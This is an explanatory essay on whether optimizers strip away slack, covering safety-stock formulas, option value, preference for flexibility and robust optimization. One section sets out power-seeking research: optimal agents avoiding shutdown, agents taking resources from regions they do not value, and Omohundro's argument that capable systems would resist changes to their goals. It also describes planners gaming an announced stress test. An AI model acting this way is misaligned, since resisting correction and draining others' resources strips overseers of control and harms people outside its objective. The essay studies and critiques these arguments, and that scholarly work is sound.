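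A single planner choosing investments for the whole chain would never stop at the threshold. A slight improvement there brings the chain an enormous benefit at an ordinary cost, so the planner would always invest more or, if output were worth too little, invest almost nothing. The planner has more control than any one firm, and that control makes the chain less fragile because the planner's objective counts everyone's losses. Better planning by the separate firms would not have the same effect, because in the model each firm already makes the best choice for itself.

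## Would a better-informed optimizer keep buffers for their option value?

Companies often size their spare stock with a standard formula:

buffer = service factor × forecast error × √(lead time).

The lead time is the number of weeks a new order takes to arrive. The forecast error is the standard deviation of the gap between forecast and actual demand in one week. The service factor depends on how much risk the company will accept. If errors follow a bell curve and are independent from week to week, a factor of 1.645 gives a 95 percent chance of not running out before the order arrives. With a weekly error of 100 units and a lead time of four weeks, the buffer is 1.645 × 100 × √4, or 329 units.

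Suppose new forecasting software halves the weekly error to 50 units. The formula now gives a buffer of about 165, with the same 95 percent chance of meeting demand. Then a rival closes without warning, and its customers order an extra 300 units. If ordinary demand matches the forecast, the old buffer would cover these orders with 29 units to spare, while the new one would fall about 135 units short. Allowing for ordinary forecast errors, the chance of covering everything would have been 56 percent with the old buffer and is 9 percent with the new one.

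The old stock was large because the forecast was poor, and it happened to protect the company against an event missing from the model. Under the formula, a better forecast means a smaller stock, but whether firms with better software really cut their stocks is an empirical question.

Despite appearances, this is compatible with Good's theorem, which says that free information never has negative value for someone who maximizes expected utility (summarized in Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). The theorem values information by the decision maker's own beliefs, and the company's beliefs did not account for the rival's closure. By those beliefs, the new software saved storage costs at no extra risk. The company could also have kept all 329 units after the upgrade, and then the better forecast would have done no harm.

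A better-informed optimizer would need a reason to keep buffers. One possible reason is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### The value of waiting

Economists developed the idea for decisions about nature. Building a dam in a wild valley is irreversible, while leaving the valley alone lets people decide later. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that people who expect to learn more about the valley's worth have an extra reason to wait, even if they are indifferent to risk. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. The OECD calls the extra value of waiting quasi-option value and lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as its conditions.

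Slack can meet all three conditions. Suppose a company owns an idle press that can make pump parts. A buyer offers $100,000 for it today, and the price will fall to $90,000 next year. There is a 40 percent chance that the company's only supplier will leave the business, and the supplier will announce its decision next year. If it leaves, the press will be worth $220,000 to the company. Otherwise the company will have no use for it.

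If the company had to make a final decision today, it would sell, because keeping the press is worth only 40 percent of $220,000, or $88,000. But it can wait for the announcement and keep the press if the supplier leaves or sell it if the supplier stays. That plan is worth $88,000 plus 60 percent of $90,000, or $142,000. Waiting costs $10,000 because the price falls, but the news is worth $52,000 to a company that still has the press.

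Without the announcement, the company would sell today. It would also sell if it could buy a similar press next year for $110,000, because selling now and buying back if necessary is worth $144,000. Pallets of pump parts are usually easy to buy back, so they have little option value of this kind except against shocks that arrive faster than new stock. Trained staff, a second supplier and a spare building take longer to replace.

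Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. When a firm makes an irreversible investment that it could have postponed, it gives up the chance to wait and should count that loss as a cost. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how their option value relates to the one he and Arrow had described. Option value can be a reason to keep slack, but it can also be a reason to delay building it, because something like a reserve depot is hard to unbuild.

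### Learning already done and learning still to come

*Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) relates the value of flexibility to how much information someone expects to receive. Jones and Ostroy had in mind decisions such as holding cash or delaying an investment, but the same reasoning applies to the idle press. In the table, the company hears a rumour next year instead of an announcement, and the rumour is equally reliable whether the supplier is leaving or staying.

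| How often the rumour is right | Value of keeping the press for a year | Best decision today |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (no information) | $90,000 | Sell |
| 60 percent | $99,600 | Sell |
| 80 percent | $120,800 | Keep |
| 100 percent | $142,000 | Keep |

A planner that expects to learn a lot will therefore keep more slack. But once it has learned the answer, it no longer has a reason to wait. If it could predict the supplier's decision perfectly today, it would sell the press at once in 60 percent of cases. The forecasting software similarly removed the reason to keep the spare stock, because it gave the company knowledge it could use immediately. So whether a better-informed optimizer keeps more slack depends on whether it already has the information or expects to get it later, and a very capable optimizer may have little left to learn about the events in its model.

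The case for waiting also depends on how information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Companies often learn what stock is for by trimming it. If that is the only way to find out, they learn nothing by keeping everything, and the case for waiting weakens. Arrow and Fisher also treated development as all or nothing, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions change when development can be partial. A company could sell a tenth of its spare pallets and watch for missed orders. It would learn about ordinary fluctuations, but very little about a shock that comes once in ten years.

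### Flexibility without a list of reasons

In the press example, the planner knows exactly what information it is waiting for. But people often want to keep their options open without being able to say why. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who chooses a menu now and picks one item from it later. This person likes a menu at least as much as any smaller menu it contains, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

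Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such a person behaves as if weighing several hidden states of the world, each with its own tastes. A later paper by the Duke economist Sadowski writes the value of a menu *A* as

*V*(*A*) = Σ μ(*s*) max *u*ₛ(*x*),

where μ(*s*) is the weight of state *s*, *u*ₛ(*x*) is the worth of item *x* in that state, and the maximum is over the items in *A*. Suppose a manager can have spare parts, a standby truck or both, and there are two hidden states with equal weight. Spare parts are worth 10 in one state and 3 in the other, and the truck is worth 2 and 9. The parts alone are then worth 6.5 and the truck alone 5.5, but having both is worth 9.5, because the manager can use whichever turns out to be better.

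The manager doesn't have to describe either state, because the theorem derives the states from choices between menus. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) reports that Kreps reinterpreted the model in 1992 as one of unforeseen contingencies. Nehring (1999) also traces a preference for flexibility to unforeseen contingencies that people anticipate in a general way.

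In Kreps's original model, different sets of hidden states could explain the same choices. Dekel and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving the person a richer set of menus, so that the number of hidden states measures how uncertain the person is about future contingencies. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer fewer options. For example, a manager may want a rule against touching the emergency stock because a successor would otherwise use it up on ordinary orders.

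This work shows that valuing slack without naming a threat can be coherent, but it gives limited help to a program that has to decide how much slack to keep. Kreps infers the weights from a person's existing preference for larger menus, whereas a planner needs the weights before it can prefer anything. Without them, the planner counts only the uses of spare stock that its model contains. Even a planner that values every extra option must decide whether a particular one is worth its storage cost.

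### Putting surprises into the model

Another approach includes surprises in the calculation. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) models people who, like the parties to Tirole's contracts, know that their list of contingencies is incomplete. They hold beliefs about how likely they are to discover a consequence they cannot currently imagine, and they assign a utility to such consequences in advance, although some may not exist. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to long time horizons. Simon Grant and John Quiggin have argued that experience can support such beliefs, since someone who has often been surprised has reason to expect more surprises.

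The company could use this idea in its stock formula. It finds in its records that demand jumped by about 300 units in one out of ten four-week lead times, each time for a different reason that its model did not include. It therefore adds a single entry, "surge of 300 from any cause", with a 10 percent chance. To keep the 95 percent service level with the new software, it now needs about 303 units instead of 165. If a surge comes, this stock has a 51 percent chance of covering it, almost as good as the 56 percent that the old buffer gave by accident.

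An optimizer can therefore keep slack for events it cannot specify, as long as someone makes it account for them. The planner buys back stock once its model includes the surge, so the fault was in the model rather than in the planner's power. The example therefore does not support claim (a).

However, the result depends heavily on the estimate. If surges come in one lead time out of 20, the planner needs only about 226 units. It then meets its 95 percent target while running out in about three surges out of four, because the target limits only how often the company runs out, not how large the shortages are. Past surprises may also be a poor guide to the size of the next one, which could be worse than anything in the demand records. Karni and Vierø's framework has room for a utility of unimaginable consequences, but people still have to choose its value.

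### Keeping one's own options open

The slack discussed so far serves the optimizer's own objective. Russell and some other AI researchers expect capable systems to keep a great deal of such slack, since it helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, its actions determine the chances of reaching each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. In a simple example, the agent can go left into room A, where it must stay, or right into a corridor that leads to rooms B and C, where it can stay forever. Its objective is to maximize its long-run average reward. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. Going left is best in two of them, and going right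 is best in the other four. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any assignment where left is best into one where right is best, so right must be best in at least as many assignments as left.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this argument. If the futures that follow one action contain a copy of the futures that follow another, with the states relabeled, then the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the relabeled reward functions. This holds however much the agent discounts later rewards, but few environments have this exact symmetry. A second theorem needs less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximize long-run average reward. These agents tend to end up where they can settle into more long-run behaviours. A shut-down agent has only one, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghosts is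 optimal for most reward functions, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

They define the power of a state roughly as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions. If each room's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state has power 1/2 when the agent has one room where it can stay, 2/3 when it can choose between two, and 3/4 when it can choose among three. An eleventh room adds less than 0.01. So an agent may have a strong reason to keep its first few options but hardly any reason to give anything up for more.

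Turner and colleagues also suggest that optimal agents in a room with a vase tend not to break it straight away, because they can break it later but cannot unbreak it. This gives little reassurance about margins that people care about but an objective leaves out, because the result counts reward functions that can give every state its own reward. Whether the vase is whole is part of the state, so hardly any of these functions are indifferent to it. An agent whose objective leaves the vase out, as in Russell's argument, loses nothing it values by breaking it.

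Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume an optimal agent that can see the whole state of a finite environment, while real agents rarely behave optimally and often see only part of their surroundings. They also count every relabeling of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good rewards. In one of their examples, an action leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal with probability only 1/3. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the optimality assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

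### Taking slack from places the agent doesn't value

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) deals directly with other people's slack. It models the universe as a set of separate regions. The agent can act in each region and move resources between them, and its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. It may be indifferent to a region, such as the one where people live, meaning that nothing that happens there changes its utility.

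"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" examines when an agent would still interfere with a region it is indifferent to. It defines a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and some extra, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If the agent can get a cheap lunch in such a region without diverting resources from its best plan, at least one optimal plan takes it. If the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

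Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how thorough this can be. Each region is a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. The agent can destroy a cell by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose its own region has four 0s and a neighbouring region it doesn't value has four cells. Using only its own region, it must burn two cells to change the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns the neighbour's four cells instead, it gets four 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if there are at least as many 0s in the regions the agent values as there are cells in a region it doesn't, every optimal plan burns all of that region's cells or all but one.

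An agent that values the region slightly may still take resources from it. In their third theorem, it does so if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that anything in the region could matter to it. For example, a planner will tie up a supplier's idle machines if it gains $50,000 by doing so and its objective includes a charge of at most $20,000 for the trouble this causes the supplier's other customers. A charge of $60,000 could stop it, if the charge is incurred when the machines are tied up.

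Power also matters in the model, because the agent trades with a region's inhabitants only as long as trade brings in more than taking would. Similarly, a small firm has to pay its supplier for spare capacity, and the supplier can refuse if the capacity is worth more as a reserve, but a firm that controls the supplier can use the capacity anyway. Both firms have the same objective, so this fits claim (b), in which power does damage together with an omission.

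An optimizer may therefore build up its own margins while it draws down those of others. A planner that pays three suppliers for first claim on their idle machines gives its company a strong buffer, and the company's records will show that it has become more resilient. Other customers who relied on the same machines without a contract lose some of their own buffer, and they may not notice until the next shortage.

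Like Turner and colleagues' results, these theorems rest on strong assumptions. The agent always finds the best plan, its utility splits neatly by region, and it stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model cannot show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. They also assume that extra resources are never harmful, which is reasonable when resources cost nothing to keep. Spare pallets cost 50 cents a day, so the model doesn't imply that a warehouse planner would hoard them.

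### Is slack a form of power?

Tarsney tries to capture what is right in these arguments without assuming regions or rewards for each state. He defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose an option that adds lotteries without removing any. If the new set extends beyond the old one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some loss or risk to get it.

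In most choices, though, as Tarsney emphasizes, each action closes off possibilities that another would leave open. The 300 spare pallets let a company keep shipping through a three-day delay, while selling them would provide money for other uses. Neither set of possibilities contains the other, so the comparison doesn't show which an agent with unknown goals would choose. An agent that wants general-purpose resources may even have a reason to sell specialized buffers. Tarsney proves that no ranking of this kind can order all of an agent's options. He thinks predictions based on power become more reliable for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, which is far from the planner's situation.

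Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that many agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

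A planner can drain other people's buffers without doing anything catastrophic, for example by using up a supplier's spare capacity with legal orders, so the doubts about extreme behaviour carry less weight here. But an agent won't necessarily do what is useful to it, and one that cares enough about the supplier's other customers will leave that capacity alone. Under the third theorem in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, caring "enough" means that the agent's concern must be able to outweigh the gain.

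Thorstad thinks systems trained on human language may well have such concerns. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused on moral grounds. But one answer about a monstrous plan is weak evidence of what an AI planner would do with a supplier's idle machines, where each order looks harmless and the people affected are out of sight.

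### If the objective might change

An optimizer that expects its objective to change could keep margins that its present objective leaves unprotected, because they have option value. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to keep a second supplier on contract, and this year's objective rewards only low costs. There is a 30 percent chance that next year's objective will count late orders, which would make the contract worth $50,000. A planner that wants to do well on both years' objectives will keep the contract, because its expected value of $15,000 exceeds its cost.

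Kreps's manager also prepares for tastes that may be different tomorrow, but the manager cares about satisfying those future tastes. A planner scored only by this year's objective would cancel the contract and save $10,000, even if it knew for certain that the company was about to change its mind. Tarsney doesn't address this case, because he assumes that his agents are certain their goals will stay the same. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's more worrying argument that most highly capable systems would try to prevent changes to their goals, since a changed goal usually means less of whatever they are pursuing now. A planner like this would have a reason to keep reserves for resisting the change, but no reason to keep the second supplier.

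## Does robust optimization protect against contingencies nobody modeled?

A planner that weighs losses by their probability will sell the stock that covers a rare delay. Robust optimization leaves probabilities out. People state a set *U* of possible data, called the uncertainty set, and the planner picks the plan *x* whose worst cost within the set is lowest:

min over *x* of [ max over *u* in *U* of *f*(*x*, *u*) ],

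where *f*(*x*, *u*) is the cost of plan *x* when the data turn out to be *u*. Every limit in the problem must also hold for all the data in the set. If the set contains delays of up to three days, the planner keeps the 300 spare pallets, because storing them costs $750 per five-day delivery cycle and a three-day delay without them costs $60,000. It keeps them even if such a delay comes once in a century. This is an extreme form of the risk aversion that cut off the largest fires in the forest model.

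### Plans that depend on the last decimal place

Robust optimization became popular partly because ordinary optimal plans turned out to be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in their data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, describe tests on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of standard problems. They left simple numbers such as 1 or 0.5 alone and changed the others at random by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 of the programs, the original optimal plan then broke at least one limit by more than half that limit's value.

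In one program, PILOT4, errors of 0.01 percent could break a limit by 450 percent. Errors that small can have that effect only if the plan adds and subtracts enormous quantities that nearly cancel. The absolute values of the terms in that limit must total at least 45,000 times the limit. The program's data include numbers like 8.598819, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski think probably describe industrial processes and are accurate to three or four digits at most. The solver's savings depended on the remaining digits.

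Robust plans that allowed for errors of 0.1 percent, ten times as large as the earlier ones, never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), which first reported the study, calls this surprising.

The same weakness appears in the design of a truss, a frame of thin bars. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized one to be as stiff as possible under a single planned load. It deformed 17 times as much under a different load only 1 percent as large. A robust design that allowed for small loads elsewhere was only 0.2 percent less stiff under the planned load. The first design's objective included only the planned load, so this looks like a case of claim (b), in which optimization power does damage together with an omission.

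### The price of robustness

In the simplest uncertainty set, each number has its own range, and all of them can take their worst values at once. Suppose 100 customers each order about 5 pallets per delivery cycle, and any order could be up to one pallet higher or lower. To cover every combination, the company needs 100 extra pallets, at $50 a day.

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget, usually written Γ, that limits how many numbers can take their worst values at once. With a budget of 20, the company needs 20 extra pallets and pays $10 a day. If the orders vary independently and every amount in the range is equally likely, total demand will exceed this stock about once in 4,000 cycles. With a budget of 10, demand will exceed the stock in about 4 percent of cycles.

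The price of robustness is how much of the objective one gives up for protection. Bertsimas and Sim calculated it for an example with 200 items of uncertain weight and a limit on their total weight. Protecting against all the weights reaching their worst values at once reduced the objective by 5.5 percent. Protecting against about 37 of them doing so reduced it by 1.5 percent and kept the chance of exceeding the limit below 0.6 percent.

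The saving depends on the assumption that errors rarely coincide, and the safety-stock formula relies on the same assumption about forecast errors in different weeks. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use a related set, an ellipsoid, which excludes the corners where all the errors are at their worst at once. They warn that relying on its probability guarantee requires strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that large ones are rare.

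### Guarding against every nearby forecast

Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic for a company that knows something about the probabilities. Distributionally robust optimization uses the company's forecast but allows for error in it. The planner considers every probability distribution within some distance of the estimated one and picks the plan whose highest expected cost across those distributions is lowest. Which distributions fall within that distance depends on how the planner measures it.

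One measure is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For a candidate distribution *Q* and an estimate *P* it is

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(*s*) ln [*Q*(*s*)/*P*(*s*)],

summed over scenarios *s*. Suppose that 10 of the last 1,000 deliveries came three days late and the rest were on time. Within a radius of 0.04, the chance of a three-day delay can rise from 1 percent to about 5 percent. But the chance of a ten-day delay stays at zero however large the radius, because *P* is zero there and any positive *Q* makes the divergence infinite. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) gives this as a reason to avoid such sets when rare events matter. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), a KL ball around a sample typically fails to contain the true distribution at all.

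Someone who thinks of the ten-day delay can fix this by adding it to the estimate. If *P* gives the delay one chance in 10,000, the same radius allows that probability to rise to about 1 percent. A KL ball therefore treats an event with a tiny probability very differently from an event left out of the estimate.

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, multiplied by how far. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes the radius as a transportation budget. If delays are measured in days, a radius of 0.1 can move 1 percent of the probability from "on time" to "ten days late", even if nobody has recorded such a delay.

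Robust optimization still considers only the scenarios in the model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that a radius of zero reproduces the ordinary plan based on past data, while a large enough radius reproduces classical robust optimization over all the scenarios in the model. If the model allows delays of at most three days, no radius will make the planner consider a longer one.

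### Covering an event without preparing for it

Using a Wasserstein ball with a very wide range gives a strange result in the stock example, even though it seems to follow that a company should use both. Suppose every delivery on record came on time and the radius is 0.2. Storing one day's worth of spare pallets costs $250 per delivery cycle and saves $20,000 if a delivery is late enough to use them up. The planner compares the storage cost with the worst expected loss.

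| Longest delay in the model | Worst distribution in the ball | Expected saving per day of stock | Stock the planner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6.7 percent of deliveries are 3 days late | $1,333 | 3 days |
| 10 days | 2 percent are 10 days late | $400 | 10 days |
| 100 days | 0.2 percent are 100 days late | $40 | None |

Adding longer delays to the model first increased the stock and then eliminated it. With a range of 100 days, the worst distribution puts a little probability on a delay so long that a few days' stock would hardly help. With no limit on the range, the ball adds $4,000 to the expected loss regardless of the stock, so it doesn't affect the decision.

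The same thing happens in the newsvendor problem, the standard model of choosing stock before demand is known. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, note that with this type of Wasserstein ball and no restriction on how demand may shift, the robust order is the same as the ordinary one. They avoid this in their own newsvendor tests by allowing only changes in average demand. So the planner may have done nothing to prepare for the event that happens, even when the set contains it.

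### Three kinds of surprise

"A contingency nobody modeled" can mean a value outside the uncertainty set, a dependence nobody represented, or a mechanism missing from the cost function. Robust methods handle these three cases very differently.

If the model allows for delays of up to 10 days, a delivery that comes 12 days late is a value outside the set. The model already includes delays, so somebody only has to extend the range. A fire at the supplier's plant is the same kind of case if its only effect on the company is a long delay, just as Maskin and Tirole's contracts can cover events they do not name.

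Dependence among the numbers is harder to notice, because each one stays within its own range. Suppose the 100 customers all sell to the same industry, so their orders rise and fall together by the same amount. The 20 extra pallets then fall short in 40 percent of cycles instead of one in 4,000. The full set would have covered this because it includes the case where every customer orders the maximum at once, but protecting against the full set costs five times as much.

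A Wasserstein ball can cover dependence between quantities if it is centered on their joint distribution. Suppose two suppliers each miss 5 percent of deliveries independently, so both miss 0.25 percent of the time. If changing one delivery from made to missed counts as a distance of one, a radius of 0.02 allows the chance of a joint failure to rise to 2.25 percent. A KL ball can also raise that chance, but only if the estimate already gives a joint failure some probability. An estimate based on observed frequencies may give it none, since there is a 78 percent chance of seeing no joint failure in 100 deliveries from each supplier.

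No choice of set helps with a mechanism that is missing from *f*, because the set changes only the numbers that enter *f*. Suppose a fire in the company's own warehouse delays shipments and also destroys the spare pallets. The cost function assumes that every pallet in stock can fill an order. If the company enlarges its set of delays, the planner may buy more pallets and store them in the same warehouse, where the fire would destroy them too.

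| Surprise | Full ranges | Budget set | KL ball around past data | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value beyond the modeled range | No | No | No | No |
| Value within the range but never recorded | Yes | Up to the budget | No | Up to the radius |
| Unrepresented dependence | Yes | Up to the budget | Only combinations on record | Up to the radius |
| Mechanism missing from the cost function | No | No | No | No |

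"Yes" means that the planner accounts for the surprise, though it may still decide that no stock is worth buying, as in the 100-day example.

### What happens to the margin outside the set

A robust plan is itself an optimum, so the planner may use up any margin that the uncertainty set doesn't require, as it does with stock. If the company has 500 spare pallets and its set covers delays of up to three days, the planner keeps the 300 pallets needed for those delays and sells the other 200. The company is then fully protected against three-day delays but less prepared for a five-day delay than before.

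Robust optimization usually gives no guarantee for contingencies outside the set it models. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call the usual guarantee "all-or-nothing" because it limits cost to a fixed maximum within the set but sets no limit outside it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, likewise reports concern that the method treats all distributions in the set equally and ignores the others.

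Protecting a plan against one kind of uncertainty can reduce its margin against another. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example where a robust plan is less robust than the ordinary plan when judged by a different uncertainty set. Li and colleagues show how this can happen with a simulated company that stocks two products, each with average demand of 50, and has room for 105 units in total. A shortage costs 3 per unit for the first product and 5 for the second. As the uncertainty set grows, the robust plan gives more of the shared space to the second product. This helps a lot if demand for that product rises, but it can leave the company worse off than the ordinary plan if demand rises mainly for the first.

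Yet some robust designs work even when errors fall far outside their uncertainty sets. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 rings by choosing how strongly to amplify each ring's signal. The goal was a nearly even response within a narrow band of directions and as little response as possible elsewhere. Without amplifier errors, the optimal design had an unwanted response of 0.018, compared with a wanted response of about 1. When the amplifiers were off by up to 0.1 percent, the unwanted response was between 97 and 536. A robust design made for errors of 0.1 percent had an unwanted response of about 0.065. With errors of 2 percent, 20 times larger than it was designed for, its unwanted response stayed below 0.072.

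Protection beyond the uncertainty set tends to survive when it is a side effect of a design change, as with the antenna, and to disappear when each unit of it costs money, as with the warehouse. The fragile antenna relied on huge signals that cancelled almost perfectly. Errors grow with the signals, so the robust version penalizes large ones and the planner avoids that arrangement. Without it, larger errors of the same kind also do little harm. The warehouse planner buys stock by the unit and can stop at the exact number required.

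None of this supports claim (a), that power alone produces fragility, because a planner that sells the extra 200 pallets is using a model that includes no delay longer than three days. It does show that worst-case planning protects only the margin needed for contingencies in its uncertainty set and leaves any margin beyond that unprotected.

### Limiting how fast losses grow

Another method, robust satisficing, starts with a cost the company can accept. The planner then minimizes *k*, the rate at which losses can grow as conditions move away from the forecast. Suppose the company accepts $1,000 per delivery cycle and the model allows delays of up to ten days. The planner spends all $1,000 on storing four days of stock, which limits costs to $1,000 plus $12,000 per day of delay, for delays in that range. With no spare stock, *k* would be $19,900 per day instead of $12,000.

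This planner spends its full allowance on slack, whereas the cost-cutting planner removed slack to save money. It still needs a limit on how long delays can be, because without one, *k* is $20,000 a day regardless of the stock. Kurtz and van Parys also show that, under common mathematical conditions, satisficing produces the same plans as ordinary robust optimization with some choice of uncertainty set. The two methods then differ mainly in what people have to specify. A manager may find it easier to say what the company can afford than how late a truck could be.

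Kurtz and van Parys propose another method, which considers sets of every size up to a maximum. For each size, it compares the plan's worst cost with the best worst cost that any plan could achieve, and it limits this gap across all sizes at once. The guarantee weakens gradually as the forecast gets worse. But it covers only errors in the numbers that enter the cost, so it also offers no protection when the model omits a mechanism.

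### How large should the set be?

The size of the set strongly affects results on data the planner hasn't seen, and there seems to be no general rule for choosing it. In tests with S&P 500 shares reported in *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints* (2026), portfolios exceeded their risk target when the size parameter was below 0.003 and missed their return target when it was above 0.047.

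An uncertainty set large enough to contain most past observations can give worse average and worst-case results than a much smaller one. Kurtz and van Parys compared sets of different sizes on a problem with 50 items, where the planner has to meet a requirement at the lowest cost while the items' costs vary. The best compromises between average and worst-case cost came from sets no more than about 12 percent of the size of one that held 99 percent of the training data. Beyond about 17 percent, both the average and the worst case got worse.

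Those successful sets did not contain a single observation from the training or test data, so the formal guarantee covered none of the cases that occurred. With 50 uncertain costs, almost any real combination of costs differs from the average in many of them at once, so it lies far from the centre. The small sets still helped because the ordinary plan relied on a few items that looked cheap, whereas robust plans diversified by spreading their purchases over more items.

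The results also depend on which bad outcomes the planner cares about. When costs had heavy tails, robust plans did well in the worst case, but they cost more than the ordinary plan at the 90th percentile, where outcomes were bad but not disastrous.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) sizes its uncertainty sets by coverage, the share of cases in which the set should contain the true values. In its test, a planner with a fixed budget chose among items of uncertain value. At coverage targets of 90 percent or more, two rival robust methods became so cautious that more than nine-tenths of their cases were degenerate. The new method did nearly as well as trusting the predictions. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) treats set quality and decision quality separately in its experiments, because a better set may leave the decision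 unchanged.

### When conditions shift

A robust plan faces a harder test when the world changes. In the coverage study, the researchers lowered the true values of the items with the highest predictions, and their method then beat the planner that trusted the predictions. But they chose a shift that punishes trust in high predictions, the kind of mistake a robust method should catch.

In the two-product example, Li and colleagues told the planner how far average demand would move but not in which direction, and tried 500 random directions. Distributionally robust plans did increasingly well compared with ordinary plans as the shifts grew, although they did worse in some directions. Robust satisficing plans did worse overall than plans that made no allowance for a shift.

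They also simulated ten stores that order stock in advance and can later move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. The planners knew that demand would rise but not by how much. Both robust planners usually ordered more stock in advance and spent less on emergency orders, which generally saved money when the increase had been underestimated. When it had been overestimated and advance orders cost only 5 per unit, the distributionally robust planner bought far too much and did substantially worse than the ordinary one, because extra stock only added cost once emergency orders had almost disappeared.

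These tests support robust optimization as protection against shifts that somebody has partly foreseen, because Li and colleagues gave their planners either the size or the direction of the shift. Their paper also cites earlier work showing that reliable learning is generally impossible when a shift may be of any kind and the original data are the only information available.

### The case for generous margins

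People who use these methods can reply that the objection sets too high a standard. Plans often fail for mundane reasons, such as a number being wrong in its fourth digit, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's tests show that protecting against such errors can barely worsen the objective value. A generous uncertainty set also covers errors from many causes that the modeler never has to name. The antenna shows that a design can even withstand errors well beyond those its makers planned for.

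Stress tests can add to this protection. A stress test puts a plan through severe scenarios chosen for the damage they could do, regardless of how likely they are. A computer simulation that uses the planner's own cost function will miss the same mechanisms as the planner. A physical drill doesn't have this limitation. If the company stops using its main warehouse for a day, it will discover that all the spare pallets are locked inside, whether or not anyone had modeled that.

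This reply has two limits. First, the planner can optimize for the test. If its objective requires it to pass an announced ten-day test, it will keep stock for ten days and sell the rest, another case of Goodhart's law. Testers can make this harder by changing the scenarios without notice. Second, large margins are expensive. Ten days of spare pump parts would cost the company $500 a day. In the NETLIB tests, protection worsened the objective by only 1 percent, but the data errors were only 0.1 percent, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski say the loss is negligible only when the uncertainty is not too large.

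## Why do living things keep redundancy under selection for efficiency?

Natural selection, unlike a stress test, tests living things under whatever conditions they happen to meet. Organisms that leave more surviving offspring pass on more of their genes, so over generations a population gets better at leaving surviving offspring, much as a schedule improves under a planner. Thick bones, unused enzymes and duplicate genes take energy to build and maintain. If strong optimizers removed all slack, billions of years of selection should have left very little.

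Many of the losses that slack prevents also reduce reproductive success, because an animal that breaks a leg may leave no more offspring. Selection can therefore protect a buffer without anyone specifying it, as long as the shocks it guards against occur.

Selection also lacks a planner's foresight. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* (Lenski, Barrick and Ofria, 2006) describes a population's genomes as a continually updated record of past environments, and such a record does not prepare a species for a threat its ancestors never met. Selection also cannot start a design afresh, as a planner could, because mutations alter existing parts.

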